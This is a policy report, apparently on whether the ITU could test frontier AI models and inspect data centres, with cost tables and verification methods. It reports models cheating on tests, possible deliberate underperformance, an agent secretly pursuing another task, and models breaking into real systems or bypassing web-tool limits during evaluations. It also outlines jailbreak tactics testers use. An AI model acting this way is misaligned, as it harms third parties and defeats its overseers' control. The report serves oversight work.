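Engineers next build imitation company networks, each with a weakness and a hidden file that proves an intruder got in, so a program can score every attempt automatically. A colleague also has to break into each network to show that the task is possible. The engineers keep the tasks secret, as the ITU's health focus group planned to do with its medical test data. This work takes months, so most of it has to be done before the model arrives.

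Institutes can get some of their tests from outside. Scale AI built DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks, in partnership with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). AI models cannot yet replace the people who design tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked several models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

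#### Running the model as an agent

Testers connect the model to software that lets it act. The model reads the screen and chooses a command, the software runs it, and the model reads the result. This continues until the model reaches the hidden file, stops trying or runs out of budget. Many testers use Inspect, a free program from the UK AI Security Institute for running such evaluations.

The results depend on how much the testers spend. Suppose the model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is:

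**1 − 0.95ⁿ**

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing a task in one independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 40 per cent with 10 attempts and over 99 per cent with 100. A criminal who can retry cheaply would find the model far more useful than a single attempt suggests. Longer attempts can also matter, since a model may solve a problem only after thousands of commands. The UK institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests may understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

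#### Comparing the model with people

A score of 30 break-ins out of 100 means little unless testers know how hard the tasks are. METR's solution, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is to time human experts on the same tasks. It then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its staff fit a logistic curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the curve is:

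**Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)**

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of three-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks.

Collecting human results for comparison is slow and expensive. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

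#### Testing the safeguards

After testing a version without safeguards, the testers try to get the same help from the version the public will use. They might pose as a security teacher, split the attack into harmless-looking requests, or run a program that rewrites a refused request thousands of times. A useful result is the number of hours of skilled work needed to get past the refusals. Testers can also check whether the developer noticed them and blocked their account.

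Two people might need three weeks to find a weakness in a frontier model. If they succeed, they have to keep the method secret until the developer has fixed the weakness.

#### Interpreting the results

A low score may mean that the model is weak, that the testers gave it poor tools, or that it did not try. A high score may mean that it cheated, for instance by finding the answer file in a hacking test instead of breaking in. Testers therefore have to read records of what the model did, and there are usually too many to read without help from another AI model.

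When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, an automated review of the model's reasoning suggested that it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but found many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI completed an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. An outside tester would not have the checklist answers without the developer's cooperation.

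The reviewing model also has to be capable enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which a second model monitored an agent for signs that it was secretly pursuing another task. Detection depended on the two models' relative strength. Testers of the most capable model may therefore need a reviewer that is almost as strong. That could mean sending records of one company's secret model to a rival company's model, and the first company would be unlikely to allow this.

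Even honest results can be imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If governments put a time horizon into a rule, they would need a statistician to interpret a model's crossing it.

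#### Reporting

Finally, the testers write up their findings, and the developer usually checks the draft for secrets and can remove a great deal. In late 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. An international tester should insist on at least that right, and on a fuller confidential report for governments.

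The table estimates what the cyber evaluation would require. The time depends mostly on how much the institute prepared in advance.

| Step | People | Compute | Premises | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Lawyer, security officer, senior tester | None | Office | Months the first time, then days |
| Threat model | 2–3 specialists | Very little | Office, or a secure room for weapons | 2–4 weeks, in advance |
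| Tasks | About 5 engineers | Modest | Sealed computer network | Months, in advance |
| Human comparison | 3 outside experts per task | Very little | The same network | Months, in advance |
| Agent runs | 4 engineers | Most of the total | Sealed network, sometimes a classified site | 3 weeks |
| Safeguards | 2 specialists | Modest | As for agent runs | 3 weeks, alongside the agent runs |
| Interpretation | The same 4 engineers, with a statistician | Modest | Secure storage for records | 2 weeks |
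| Reporting | The same team and the lawyer | None | Secure storage | 1 week |

If everything is ready, the institute could report six weeks after receiving the model. The developer would then have two weeks to fix any problem before the planned release, which may not be enough for a serious one.

### Who tests now, and on what authority

Most testing of unreleased frontier models depends on the developer's consent. The European Union is the main exception.

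| Body | Money | Staff | How it gets access | Recent output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | Over 100 technical staff | Agreements with developers | Tests of more than 30 models, a trends report, Inspect |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | About $10 million a year | A small team | Voluntary agreements | Assessments of US and foreign models, few of them public since mid-2026 |
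| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work | Legal power, backed by fines | Code of practice for developers |
| METR | Donations | 11 contributors to its November 2026 study | Public models, or consent | Time horizons, reports on individual developers |

The UK's institute, AISI, is the largest of the specialized teams. According to the annual report of DSIT, the UK's technology department, AISI has agreements with the major frontier developers. AISI's website lists leaders who have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts the US centre's $10 million budget at about an eighth of AISI's.

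The US centre was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and also assesses models from rival countries. A recent example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download the model, so the centre could test it without the company's permission.

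Estimates of what the US centre needs vary widely. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million and considers that inadequate. A bill in the House of Representatives would authorize $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on technical experts.

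The centre has problems besides money. In April 2026 it hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August Congress was asking why it had stopped publishing its reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Supporters of the change hope it will bring the centre more influence and funding, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. Working inside an international organization would give testers some protection from any single government, though they would face pressure from many governments.

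Under the AI Act, the European Commission can test a general-purpose AI model without the developer's consent. It can demand documents about the model and, if these are not enough or it needs to investigate a serious risk, evaluate the model itself. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with this work. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require developers to wait for an EU test before each release.

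METR is a research group with no legal powers, but it can evaluate any model that the public can use. Its capacity is limited, and it says it may measure models late or skip some releases. That is reasonable for a research group, but a body that administers binding rules could hardly skip a model for lack of staff time.

Developers who consent to testing can supply unreleased versions of their models, explain odd results and answer questions that no law anticipated, but they can also withdraw their cooperation. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after security incidents in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pause was a sensible precaution, and Anthropic also briefly stopped its own tests of unreleased models. Still, a tester with a legal duty to examine every model could not rely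 on access that a developer may suspend, even for good reasons.

### Longer tasks cost more to build

Tests become less useful as models improve, because testers can no longer tell how capable a model is once it solves nearly every task. METR's first set of tasks was close to that point by early 2026, according to Cotra, who works there. METR had found that models' time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

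Progress has since accelerated. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check. Capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", according to the study's full title.

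Task length directly affects the budget. Suppose a testing body adds 20 tasks a year at the models' current limit and pays three experts CHF 120 an hour to attempt each one:

20 tasks × 3 experts × 27 hours × CHF 120 ≈ CHF 194,000

If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a 27-hour time horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The same 20 tasks would then cost almost CHF 2 million in experts' time. Few skilled engineers would agree to spend seven weeks on a test, and by the time they finished, developers would have released more capable models.

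Good test tasks are still worth paying for because they make estimates more precise. When METR added longer tasks in January 2026, the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

A computer also cannot score every kind of task. METR's new set includes tasks that require judgement, such as designing an evaluation, and people have to grade them. An attacker's work also depends partly on judgement, because choosing which company to attack and when to stay quiet has no predetermined right answer. Testers who measure only what a program can score may miss these skills.

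A testing body could avoid some of these costs because it does not always need to compare a model with humans. If a model takes over a realistic copy of a hospital network, governments have reason to worry no matter how long a human expert would have taken. Measuring how long humans take is more useful for tracking trends and predicting when a model will become dangerous. A small unit could pay for these measurements on a few tasks and leave the other tasks to researchers.

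### Tests that escape onto the internet

A test of hacking ability can cause a real break-in. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Three of its models had compromised real systems belonging to three organizations during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which an attacker tries to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company running the tests, had misunderstood each other, and the test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, after OpenAI reported that its own models had accessed systems at the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

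In October Anthropic disclosed less serious cases from its evaluations and everyday internal use. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company nonetheless suspended live web access for its internal evaluations.

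Any host of such tests would need similar precautions. Before every evaluation, engineers would have to seal the test network and have someone else try to find a way out. Anthropic has also built a program that monitors for models trying to escape their test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company found several mistakes in how staff had set up its test environments, although none led to a break-in outside them. If a leading developer makes such mistakes, a new unit at the ITU would too.

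Sealing the network also makes tests more expensive. An agent that books travel or searches for a victim's email address needs websites to work with, so engineers have to build convincing imitations. If the imitations are poor, the model may recognize the test and behave differently.

If a model escaped during an ITU test, the problem would be diplomatic as well as technical. A model being tested in Geneva might break into the computers of a ministry in a member state. UN agencies are immune from most lawsuits, so the ministry might be unable to claim damages in court. Governments would need to agree in advance on who pays, who investigates and who has the authority to stop the tests.

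### What the ITU could buy with its present budget

The ITU's regular budget for 2026 and 2027 includes CHF 842,000 of capital spending, which pays for lasting equipment. The information services department gets CHF 400,000 of this, conferences and publications get CHF 296,000, and the radio Bureau gets CHF 146,000. A server with eight leading AI chips costs several hundred thousand francs, so the whole amount might buy two or three. The standards Bureau has no capital line, only CHF 100,000 over the two years for premises, furniture and equipment.

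This comparison somewhat understates the ITU's capacity. Closed models run on the developer's computers, and testers mostly pay to use them or get free access. The ITU could also rent compute. Its information services department has CHF 12.7 million over two years for outside contracts, and the budget moves CHF 5 million into a separate information technology fund. But the ITU needs this money to run and replace its everyday systems, and the budget sets none of it aside for testing AI models.

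The bigger gap is in secure premises. Developers would take a serious risk by giving an unreleased model without safeguards to an organization whose ordinary offices host delegates from nearly every country. The ITU would need a separate network, controlled rooms, vetted staff and outside security checks. It could instead ask to test on developers' premises, which would cost less and keep the model safer, but the developers could watch the testers and learn the secret tasks.

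### Could outside laboratories do the testing?

The ITU already has a way to get products tested without testing them itself. Its conformity and interoperability programme, which members set up around 2010, helps buyers find out whether equipment meets ITU standards and works with other equipment. The programme also organizes joint test events, trains engineers and helps developing countries set up their own test centres.

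One ITU Recommendation, for example, sets speech-quality limits for hands-free phone systems in cars, such as how long the sound may be delayed, and specifies how to measure speech quality. A manufacturer that chooses to take part sends its product to an outside laboratory whose competence an accreditation body has checked. If the product passes, the manufacturer can apply to list it in the ITU's public conformity database. ITU staff handle the paperwork, and a committee of members' experts decides which laboratories to recognize.

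Tests hosted by the ITU can produce useful results. In 2014 it hosted tests of mobile phones with car hands-free systems, and most of the phones did not meet its standard. Car makers could then tell customers which phones worked well.

This arrangement depends on an agreed pass mark and on competent laboratories getting nearly the same result. Frontier AI meets neither condition. Governments have not agreed on how many simulated companies a model may break into before it is too dangerous to release. The right limit probably depends on who will use the model, how good its safeguards are and what criminals can already do without it. Two laboratories could get different results from the same model if one gave it better tools or more compute.

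The ITU could still adapt the programme by recognizing laboratories without certifying models. A Recommendation could require a sealed network, a minimum number of attempts at each task, a check for cheating and a report that states how much compute the testers used. The ITU could check the laboratories by having each one test the same older model and comparing the results, as accreditation bodies already do in other fields. Governments would then get a measurement they could trust and decide for themselves how to respond.

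Pass marks might be possible for a few narrow questions. For example, a standard could require that a laboratory's specialists fail to get a specified kind of weapons help from the public version of a model within 100 hours of trying. The result would depend as much on the specialists' skill as on the model, and a new way around the model's safeguards could invalidate a pass from the month before.

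Manufacturers normally choose and pay the laboratories that test their products, and a laboratory that depended on contracts from a few frontier developers would be reluctant to fail their models. The ITU could reduce that pressure by assigning laboratories at random and collecting the fees itself.

The incidents at Anthropic also show that an organization remains responsible for tests it contracts out. If an ITU-recognized laboratory left a network open, governments would blame the ITU. Its staff would therefore need enough expertise to inspect a test environment, even if they never ran a test themselves. Recognizing laboratories looks like the most realistic use of the programme, provided the staff have that expertise. No one can yet measure the safety of a frontier model well enough to justify a label certifying it as safe.

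### What a minimum testing unit would cost

If members wanted the ITU to run tests itself, the smallest useful unit would probably test models only for cyber attack capabilities, because computers can score most of the tasks and staff would not have to handle secret biological information. This assumes 15 new models a year, in line with the moving threshold for a registry.

Each model would occupy four engineers for six weeks, or 24 weeks of work. At 40 working weeks a year, 15 models would require nine engineers. Two people would test safeguards for three weeks per model, which requires slightly more than two posts, so the unit would have three. It would also need five engineers to build tasks, three to run and secure the network, and a statistician. A head, a lawyer and an administrator would bring the total to 24 people.

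The unit would run 100 tasks five times each at an average compute cost of CHF 100 per attempt, then repeat the 20 hardest five times at CHF 1,000 per attempt. That comes to CHF 150,000 per model, or CHF 2.25 million a year. Compute is the least certain figure in the estimate because prices differ greatly between models. Secure premises and equipment are assumed to cost CHF 3 million to build, spread over five years, plus CHF 400,000 a year to run.

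| Yearly cost | Ordinary ITU pay | Technical staff at twice the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | CHF 5.0 million | CHF 9.5 million |
| Compute | CHF 2.3 million | CHF 2.3 million |
| Human experts for 20 new tasks | CHF 0.2 million | CHF 0.2 million |
| Secure premises and equipment | CHF 1.0 million | CHF 1.0 million |
| Overhead at 23.7% | CHF 2.0 million | CHF 3.1 million |
| **Total** | **CHF 10.5 million** | **CHF 16.1 million** |

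The first column is based on CHF 214,000 for each of the 21 technical staff, which is what a senior engineer in the radio Bureau costs, and the ITU average of CHF 182,000 for each of the other three. AI companies pay much more than the ITU, so the second column is probably closer to the actual cost.

States would have to raise their contributions by about 9 per cent to pay for the unit, or 14 per cent if its staff were paid more. Even at the lower pay, the unit would cost three-quarters as much as the Standardization Sector and more than two and a half times as much as a registry that checks declarations. Building the secure premises alone would cost more than three times the ITU's two-year capital budget.

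At about CHF 0.8 to the dollar, the US centre's $10 million is CHF 8 million and the UK institute's budget is roughly CHF 64 million. The estimate is near the bottom of the range that governments pay. Both national bodies can also draw on their countries' intelligence services and weapons laboratories. The ITU would have to develop or borrow such expertise before it could test for biological or chemical risks.

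The unit's nine engineers could test two models at once, so if four developers planned releases for the same month, two would have to wait or release without a test. More staff would shorten the queue, but they would be idle in quiet months unless they could build new test tasks. Costs would also rise as models took on longer work. If the cost of an attempt grew in proportion to METR's time horizons, compute would cost more than CHF 22 million a year after 12 months. Falling prices would offset some of this, but a fixed two-year budget would not suit costs that can change this quickly.

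## Inspecting developers and data centres

A developer could send testers a cautious version of a model and give customers a more capable one, or switch off a safeguard the week after the test. Inspectors therefore check that the tested model is the one in use, that the developer trained it as declared, that the chips are where they should be, and that the safeguards still work. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board describes AI verification similarly, as independent confirmation of a system's training, abilities and safety testing. The ITU has called verification foundational to AI governance, but none of its staff do this work.

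### From a declaration to a finding

No international agreement yet provides for inspecting AI data centres, so the procedure exists only in proposals. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty article by article. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff, but leaves open which organization should do the checking.

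Suppose a company has a data centre with 50,000 AI chips in 700 racks. The company says it used the chips over the past three months to train one model and to serve customers.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, each government would start by declaring, within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The declaration would give the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections, and the government would update it at least every 90 days. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, inspectors would also receive the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. These limits are very low because MIRI wants to stop AI progress. A treaty that only supervised frontier models could set them thousands of times higher.

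*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a "hardware inventory report" for data centres, similar to the itemized lists of material that nuclear plants already file. It rates the feasibility of this report as low because no organization has the power to demand one.

Next, inspectors visit the site and compare the racks with the list. They don't need to open every rack. If they want a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, the number of racks to check at random is roughly:

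**n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/D))**

Here *N* is the number of racks and *D* the number that don't match the declaration. Nuclear inspectors use a formula of this kind to decide how many containers to check. Data-centre inspectors have to open many more racks to find a small violation than a large one. If the company has misdeclared 35 of its 700 racks, they need to open 58, but if it has misdeclared only seven, they need to open 244.

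Counting chips doesn't show what the company used them for, so inspectors also need records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors store a timestamped hash of all traffic between the data centre and the outside world. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The company would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes.

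Inspectors could also repeat part of a training run. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Inspectors could pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, rerun the training between them, and check whether the result matches the later checkpoint. Repeating a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take 64 H100s about 18 days, if they ran at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic. Inspectors would need their own computers, since the developer could rig its machines to give the expected answer.

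The same records help inspectors check that the model in use is the one the testers examined. The testers can keep a hash of the model they received, and inspectors can compare it with a hash of the model on the company's servers. Inspectors can also rerun a sample of customers' requests to see whether the declared model and its safeguards give the recorded answers. This is difficult because a model can give slightly different answers to the same request, even on identical chips. The requests may also contain private information.

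Analysts then add up the compute. At the same speed, 50,000 H100s can perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The time declared for training, serving customers and sitting idle should account for all of it. A 5 per cent error is 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so a company could train a substantial model within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues accept a similar limit and aim to detect only the use of thousands of chips over several months.

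Finally, somebody has to decide what a discrepancy means. A missing rack may be out for repair. If inspectors ran a monthly power check at 400 honest sites, and 1 per cent of checks gave a false alarm, they would have 48 false alarms a year to investigate. Nuclear inspectors report apparent violations to governments, which decide on the response. MIRI's draft gives this political role to a council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. Baker and colleagues point out that refusing to cooperate could count as evidence of a violation. This rule is important because a guilty company has a strong incentive to delay.

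### What inspectors could use today

Visits are the most mature technique. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also lists video walkthroughs, in which an auditor tells someone on site where to point the camera. These are cheaper and less intrusive than visits, but the operator still controls what is out of view.

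Inspectors could use cameras and gate controls to watch a site between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that joint gate monitoring would take less than two years to set up, since data centres already have fences and cameras. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras and point them at the chips.

Monitoring the chips' work from outside is still at the research stage. Power use can reveal quite a lot, because training a model and serving customers draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements on an Nvidia H200, and the related data include a realistic form of evasion, in which training is hidden inside declared customer service. But testing a chip in a laboratory is very different from monitoring a data centre with thousands of them, run by a company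 that may be trying to deceive the sensors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users could disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

| Technique | What it can confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and serial numbers | Which chips are on site | Usable now |
| Video walkthroughs | Roughly the same, with less certainty | Mostly established |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost anything staff know | Usable now, but results are unpredictable |
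| Cameras and gate controls | That nobody has moved or changed chips | Under two years |
| Signal delay | A chip's approximate location | New, little experience |
| Power and current sensors | Whether chips are training or serving | Laboratory research |
| Traffic recording | Whether declared work matches the data exchanged | Research |
| Repeating part of a training run | That the declared run produced the model | Research |
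| Security features in chips | What code and models the chips ran | Partly in use, not yet secure enough |

Chip security features could eventually replace many visits. Scher and colleagues think good versions would take two to five more years to develop, plus more time to fit them to chips. Until then, their draft places inspectors on site and requires companies to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

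An inspectorate that started work tomorrow could therefore confirm the number and location of declared chips fairly well, but it would have much more trouble confirming what they were used for. It would have to rely on documents, interviews and the developer's own logs, and a determined government could help a company falsify all three. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about the longer term. It concludes that research and policy work done now can reduce the cost of verification and the security concerns it raises, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary of the report.

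### Sites that nobody declared

These methods work only at sites that inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most pay more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as violations require less compute.

Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. The data centres it has identified house only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI uses public sources and looks for the largest sites, so intelligence agencies can surely find more. Still, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

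Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. At the speed assumed above, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, but it would need almost four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, during which somebody might notice it or talk. Satellite images could therefore help enforce a rule about the largest training runs, but they would be almost useless against someone determined to break a very strict one.

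A body without intelligence agencies could at least collect public information. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has software that gathers news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Analysts confirm or discard each item, often in less than an hour a day. Krawec considers an equivalent for AI one of the easiest tools to build because it needs nobody's permission. The ITU could do this with a small team, though its members might object to staff keeping files on them.

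### What three inspectorates cost

The IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the nuclear test ban organization in Vienna check compliance with treaties. Their costs are a rough guide to what AI inspection would require.

| | IAEA safeguards | OPCW verification | Test ban organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | €171.4 million | €33.2 million in 2026 | About $130 million for all its work |
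| Inspectors | About 350 | Probably 100 to 150 | Trained experts on call, no standing force |
| What they cover | Over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations | About 5,000 industrial plants, plus military sites | 321 planned monitoring stations |
| Inspections a year | Nearly 3,000 | 210 industrial ones in 2026, 241 in 2027 | None yet |
| Laboratories | Its own near Vienna, plus partners in member states | Its own near The Hague, plus partners | 16 in member states |
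| Access | Regular visits, some at 24 hours' notice | Routine visits, and surprise ones if a member asks | On-site inspection only once the treaty is in force |

The IAEA's figure is the nuclear verification line in IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). At about CHF 0.93 to the euro, it comes to CHF 159 million a year, almost as much as the ITU's entire regular budget. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the money also supported nearly 1,400 cameras, checks on more than 24,000 seals, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 satellite images. Dividing the budget by the number of inspections gives:

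€171.4 million ÷ 3,000 ≈ €57,000 per inspection

The cost per inspector is more useful for planning. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* reports 350 inspectors, which works out at about €490,000 each, including laboratories, equipment and support staff. The inspectors spent just over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is only about 40 days each, and the rest of the year goes on travel, preparation, training and analysis. The per-inspector figures are approximate because they combine data from different years.

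At the OPCW, the same division gives about €158,000 per industrial inspection in 2026. This overstates the cost of an inspection because the money also pays for processing declarations and for other verification. An extra inspection appears to be much cheaper than the average. The organization plans 31 more inspections in 2027 than in 2026 and a €963,000 increase in verification spending, or about €31,000 for each additional inspection (OPCW, 2025). Most of the expense seems to be the fixed cost of having inspectors, laboratories and procedures.

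Tight budgets reduce the number of inspections. India's delegation urged the OPCW to return to 241 inspections a year, its usual number before the COVID-19 pandemic (*Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, 2025). The OPCW and the IAEA planned their latest budgets without an increase for inflation, a constraint familiar to the ITU.

The nuclear test ban organization is an example of an inspectorate that governments built before granting it powers. It monitors for nuclear explosions with sensors around the world and has worked well for years. But its 1996 treaty is not in force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Nobody can request an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, so there is no cost per inspection to report. Even then, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve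 each inspection.

#### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear inspectors look for physical materials such as uranium, which they can weigh and which leaves traces that a laboratory can detect years later. An AI model is a file that a company can copy or delete within hours without leaving physical traces. Chips are more like uranium because they are scarce, countable and hard to make. But every chip can do both permitted and forbidden work, and can switch between them in minutes.

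The IAEA does most of its work in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at civilian sites that they offer. An AI inspectorate with similar rules would have extensive rights in countries such as Estonia but very few in the United States and China, where the frontier developers are. The OPCW is a better precedent because its rules on industrial inspections bind all members, large and small.

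Even strong legal rights to inspect don't guarantee access. After military attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, the IAEA lost access to many sites. By November its inspectors had returned to facilities that the attacks had not affected, but its Director General told governments that full inspections had not yet resumed (IAEA, 2025). An AI inspectorate would face the same problem if a government closed its data centres during a crisis, when other governments would most want to know what was happening inside.

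### How the ITU learns of violations now

The ITU has no inspectors. It hears about violations of the Radio Regulations mainly from the governments that suffer from them.

Article 16 of the regulations creates an international monitoring system made up of stations that governments nominate and usually run themselves. The radio Bureau publishes a list of the stations and can ask a government to take measurements, which the government does if it considers this practicable. The Bureau also has agreements with several countries that operate large antennas for tracking satellite signals, so it can obtain measurements without owning an antenna. These arrangements cost the ITU very little and are probably its most useful precedent for AI.

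When one country's transmitter disrupts another's, the affected government first contacts the other government directly. If that fails, it can ask the Bureau for help. The Bureau's staff study the evidence, write to the government responsible and, if necessary, prepare a report for the Radio Regulations Board, but they don't enter the site. The regulations do let governments carry out some inspections. When a foreign ship visits a country, that country's officials may ask to see the ship's radio licence and, if something is wrong, examine the equipment.

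This system can identify who is causing interference. In 2024 Sweden, France and other European countries complained of interference with their satellites. They had located the source of the signals, but Russia replied that it found nothing at fault. In July the Board concluded that the signals came from ground stations in the areas of Moscow, Kaliningrad and Pavlovka, and asked Russia to stop them. The ITU could publish its conclusion and keep writing to Russia, but it couldn't send anyone to inspect the antennas.

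Iran's complaint about Starlink, the satellite internet service of the US company SpaceX, is closer to the AI case. Iran objected that people were using Starlink terminals on its territory without permission and supplied evidence that the terminals worked there. The Board sided with Iran and asked the United States and Norway, which had filed the satellites with the ITU, to have the terminals disabled. SpaceX knew best where its terminals were, but the Board had to go through governments because the company answers to them and has no direct obligations to the ITU. The same would be true of an AI developer unless a treaty provided otherwise.

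A training run in Texas, unlike radio interference, produces no signal that a government in Africa or Europe can detect. If the ITU relied on member states to report AI violations, most reports would come from the few states with powerful intelligence agencies, which would rarely want to reveal how they knew. ITU staff would then have to judge accusations between rivals without being able to check them.

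### How large an AI inspectorate would be

The size of an inspectorate depends mainly on how many sites it covers. In the low case, it inspects only the data centres that are already easy to find, which hold 15 per cent of 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. If these sites average 100,000 chips each, there are 30 of them. The low case also assumes ten frontier developers.

The high case assumes 30 developers, including companies somewhat behind the frontier. It also assumes that inspectors cover almost all large AI data centres. If the average site has 50,000 chips, 20.2 million chips would fill about 400 sites. That average is a guess, and some chips are in much smaller sites, so the real number could be well above 400.

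In both cases, inspectors visit each data centre twice a year and each developer's offices four times. A visit takes four people five days, or 20 inspector-days. Each inspector spends 40 days a year on site, as at the IAEA, and costs the same as an IAEA inspector, about CHF 455,000 including all support.

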